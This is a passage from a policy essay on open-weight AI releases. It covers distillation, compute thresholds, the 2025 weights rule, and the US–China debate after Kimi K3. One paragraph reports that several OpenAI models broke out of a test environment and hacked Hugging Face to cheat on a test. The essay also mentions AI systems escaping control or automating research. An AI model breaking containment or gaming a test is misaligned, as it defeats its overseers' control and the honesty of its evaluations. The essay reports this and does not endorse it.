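The measured rate of 10 would give 12 months in every row, which is wrong for both kinds of rival. If distilling an equally good closed model reduces the compute needed fourfold, a rival that can do this starts only 2.5-fold short of compute and catches up in seven months, so an open release saves it seven months. The same release saves 17 months for a rival with no such model to learn from. Applying the first rival's catch-up time to the second would therefore underestimate the value of the release by ten months.

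The measured rate would also be a poor guide to the following years. Once every developer distils, the fourfold saving can't be gained again, so replacement compute falls fivefold a year instead of tenfold unless distillation itself keeps improving.

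## What the estimates imply for release limits and compute thresholds

A release limit works, at most, until those it targets can get an equally capable model another way. Estimates of g help show how long that takes, but people who accept the same estimates still disagree about whether the delay justifies the limit's drawbacks.

### The case that a restriction buys only months

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can keep track of the few companies that build the best models at any date. But to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the American power grid, it would have to watch more and more people as the compute needed to reproduce that ability fell. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium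 in the soil. She expects an indefinite ban on access to become both more invasive and less effective.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws the same contrast. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and the controls were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

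This argument holds only if replacement compute falls quickly for small developers as well as large ones. Toner's evidence is that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. But that evidence is partly about running models rather than training them. A small model that runs on a gaming chip exists because somebody with a cluster trained and published it. If nobody published weights, the owner of the gaming chip would have to wait much longer to do the same task.

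The case for restricting releases also depends on what benefits would be lost. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies signed in July, asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier, and that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the initial signatories. A later version of the letter lists more than 200 organisations, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

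*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a case in which an open-weight model helped defenders. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

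A restriction in one country may achieve even less. Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably would not slow China and would move the rest of the world to Chinese models. This holds only if Chinese developers keep publishing and can catch up without American weights. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen frontier weights are worth little to a buyer if open models are only a couple of months behind. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to overtake the leaders.

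### The case that months matter

One release may put a rival only a few months ahead, but a series of releases keeps the rival ahead of where its own training would put it for as long as the releases continue. This holds only if the newest model stays noticeably better at something that matters.

Toner thinks months are useful if people prepare during them. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on what models can do. Toner's rough examples of preparation include teaching operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling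 protective equipment. Better forecasts also help, because learning of a danger three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its spread by three months.

This argument holds only if people can build defences within the buffer. That is plausible for some software, and it is why Anthropic first gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted to fix their systems. Biology looks much worse. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defences would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. A lag of four to seven months would be too short to build them. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive together.

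The third argument is that a model can be dangerous without being the best. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges the government to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States even if an American model is better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests.

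This argument requires evidence that the model let attackers do something they could not do before, but it does not require an estimate of g. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that this is common, because an attacker also needs expertise, computing power and a motive. He says there may or may not be groups that have all of these and lack only a better model.

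### The 2025 rule on model weights

The American rule of January 2025 was meant to control advanced weights while keeping the benefits of openness. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need permission to send most countries the closed weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could be exempt under certain conditions, but the bureau would normally refuse everyone else. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted that the threshold was roughly double the compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the rule affected no existing model.

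The American rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even one that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer anywhere in the world could therefore loosen the rule by publishing a better model. If the rule had been in force in July 2026, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 would have exempted every closed model weaker than K3. With open models four to seven months behind closed ones, the rule would have covered each new closed model for about that long.

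The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that nothing replaced it and that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

The government has since restricted particular closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order of June 12, 2026, that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The Next Web calls this the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic made a catch-up argument against the order, objecting that other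 models, including GPT-5.5, already offered the ability that had worried officials.

### What a fixed threshold catches after two years

The table shows how slow and fast algorithmic progress would have affected the 10^26 FLOP threshold if it had stayed in place from January 2025 to January 2027.

| After two years | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model of January 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
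| H100s needed to do that in 100 days | 3,200 | 290 |
| FLOP that the 2025 methods would have needed to match a new 10^26 FLOP model | 9 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

To keep covering models with the same abilities, the bureau would have had to lower the threshold to a ninth of its original level at the slow rate of algorithmic progress, or to a hundredth at the fast rate. If the threshold stayed the same, a developer could use that smaller amount of compute to train a model as capable as one the rule once covered, without triggering the rule.

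A rival that started with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and expanded it 2.5-fold a year would reach 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, still below the threshold. But if it knew the new methods, it could use that compute to train a model that would have required far more in 2025: 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP if algorithmic progress followed the slow rate, or 6.25 × 10^27 if it followed the fast one.

For leading developers, the error goes the other way. The compute used in their training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer whose largest run was at half the threshold in January 2025 would be training at about 12 times the threshold two years later. A fixed threshold still covers the leaders, but it soon covers many ordinary models too. It works tolerably for identifying frontier developers but fails as a limit on a particular ability.

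Compute was only a rough guide to a model's ability even when the rule was new. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally capable, but by the catalogues' estimates, Grok 3 was well above the threshold and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below it.

### Thresholds that have to fall

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan he examines would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and have countries inspect one another.

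Barnett describes two ways better methods would weaken the plan. At first, developers could train dangerous models in monitored data centres while staying under the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Later, developers could train such models on clusters too small to monitor. He thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

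A single H100 can do about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, which is 29,000 times less than 10^26. By the formula, replacement compute would fall that far in roughly 9.4 years if g is 3, 4.5 years if it is 10 and 2.5 years if it is 60. The real times are probably longer, since some of the largest gains help only large runs and one chip has little memory. But inspectors would have difficulty well before then, because at g = 10 they would be looking for clusters of 290 chips within two years.

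In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries could probably verify many agreements if they had the political will, but they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. Another difficulty is that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres even without algorithmic progress.

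Barnett therefore concludes that governments would also have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He admits that they would struggle to enforce such restrictions, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves.

He considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because governments would then have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. He argues that preventing its training would be much easier. Nobody knows in advance which model will make restraint impossible, so he wants governments to start tracking chips and testing models now.

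Barnett and Toner both expect dangerous abilities to become cheap, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Toner sees this as a reason to prepare society for the spread of these abilities, while Barnett sees it as a reason to act while training still needs large clusters. They disagree largely because they have different dangers in mind. Toner writes about misuse by people, and says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, where she has little faith in adaptation. Barnett includes models that could automate AI research and so produce more dangerous successors. A few months of preparation help a lot if the worst that can happen is a series of attacks that defenders can learn from, but much less if the first failure can't be reversed.

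### Washington and Beijing after Kimi K3

Four days after Moonshot announced K3, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving an effort to ban Chinese models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the report and quotes Chinese experts who said a ban would not halt China's progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

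Much of the American argument concerned how K3 had caught up. If Moonshot depended on American models, cutting off its access to their outputs would slow it down. The House committee holds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. But Uren reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and that the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks its importance is exaggerated and declining. The two sides disagree about how fast Chinese developers would progress without American models, which nobody has measured.

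Ball also argued that open weights slow frontier AI development by discouraging investment in it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and calls for ending export controls that miss their aims.

The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models, and by mid-October it had not put any developer on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government also has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this in *US Government's AI Risk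 Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He opposes banning open weights as a category but wants to outlaw any model that fails its assessment. Critics reply that copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a few hosting sites and run them on a few companies' clouds, which American law can reach.

In November the House committee rejected the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. Its main evidence is a September report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the report is weaker evidence that the gap has closed than that a lag of that length is unsafe, because anyone can now download a model with an ability that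 Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

The Chinese debate starts from a shortage of compute. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of American compute and was two years behind as a result. They see open weights as a way to compensate, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. If a 20-fold gap in compute takes two years to make up, better methods and new chips together make up a factor of about 4.5 a year. The measured lag is far shorter, at around half a year. China may have concentrated its chips in a few large training runs or learned from American models, or the tests may overstate its models' abilities.

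Several Chinese scholars favour sorting models into tiers. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers should publish basic models after a simple filing, frontier models should undergo security assessments and export controls, and the most sensitive models should mostly stay closed. Because the tiers depend on a model's capabilities and sensitivity, they would not go out of date as a fixed FLOP threshold does. The tiers are not law, though the Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

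An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the chips to use such large models at a threatening scale and the United States has better ones. Webster adds that because China is behind, the Americans will probably be the first to discover if advanced models are dangerous. Chinese officials may therefore expect to have time to stop the next release. They would have to recognise the danger and act within about six months, and they couldn't recall anything already published.

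### A ban, a delay or no limit

Suppose a developer finishes a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a government can let it publish the model immediately, make it wait a year or ban publication permanently. A rival has a tenth of the compute, gets no new chips and knows all the current methods. The table shows how many months pass before the rival has an equal model, not counting its own training run. In the last column, another developer outside the government's reach publishes an equal model after six months.

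| Policy | Slow depreciation (g = 3) | Fast depreciation (g = 10) | Equal model published elsewhere after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay of 12 months | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Permanent ban | 25 | 12 | 6 |

If depreciation is fast, a permanent ban holds this rival back no longer than a one-year delay does. The ban's additional effect is on people who cannot train such a model themselves. By the same formula, a group with sixteen H100s would wait 39 months, as would many universities and small companies. That wait is a benefit only if the ability is more useful to criminals than to everyone else.

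The choice matters more when depreciation is slow. A ban keeps the rival waiting for 25 months, while a model published after a year still saves it 13 of those months. A government that believes g is near 3 therefore has a stronger reason to consider a long restriction. It should also expect the restriction to do more harm to people who depend on open models, because they too would wait longer for a substitute.

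In the last column, the rate hardly matters because the ban and the delay both stop having an effect when somebody else publishes. This is the strongest reason to doubt restrictions by a single country. It also explains why MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on a few narrow dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

Toner values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and says that delaying open releases of new abilities by a year or two is not far from her view. If every open release is delayed by a year, the public is always a year behind, but no ability is permanently off limits and defenders get a year with each new one. A government can also extend a delay if the defences aren't ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise looks for a middle way between open and closed.

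A delay would also keep newer models from defenders. GLM-5.2 was only weeks old when Hugging Face used it to investigate the break-in. Under a general one-year delay, the company would have had to use an open model from mid-2025. A delay limited to models with a particular dangerous ability would restrict defenders less, but somebody would have to test for that ability first. Anthropic asks for such tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

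The right length for a release limit also depends on the danger. A year may be enough to find and fix flaws in widely used software, but it would not be enough to develop and stockpile treatments for an engineered virus. If the compute embodied in a model loses value quickly, even a permanent ban would not hold back a rival with a tenth of the compute for much longer than a year.
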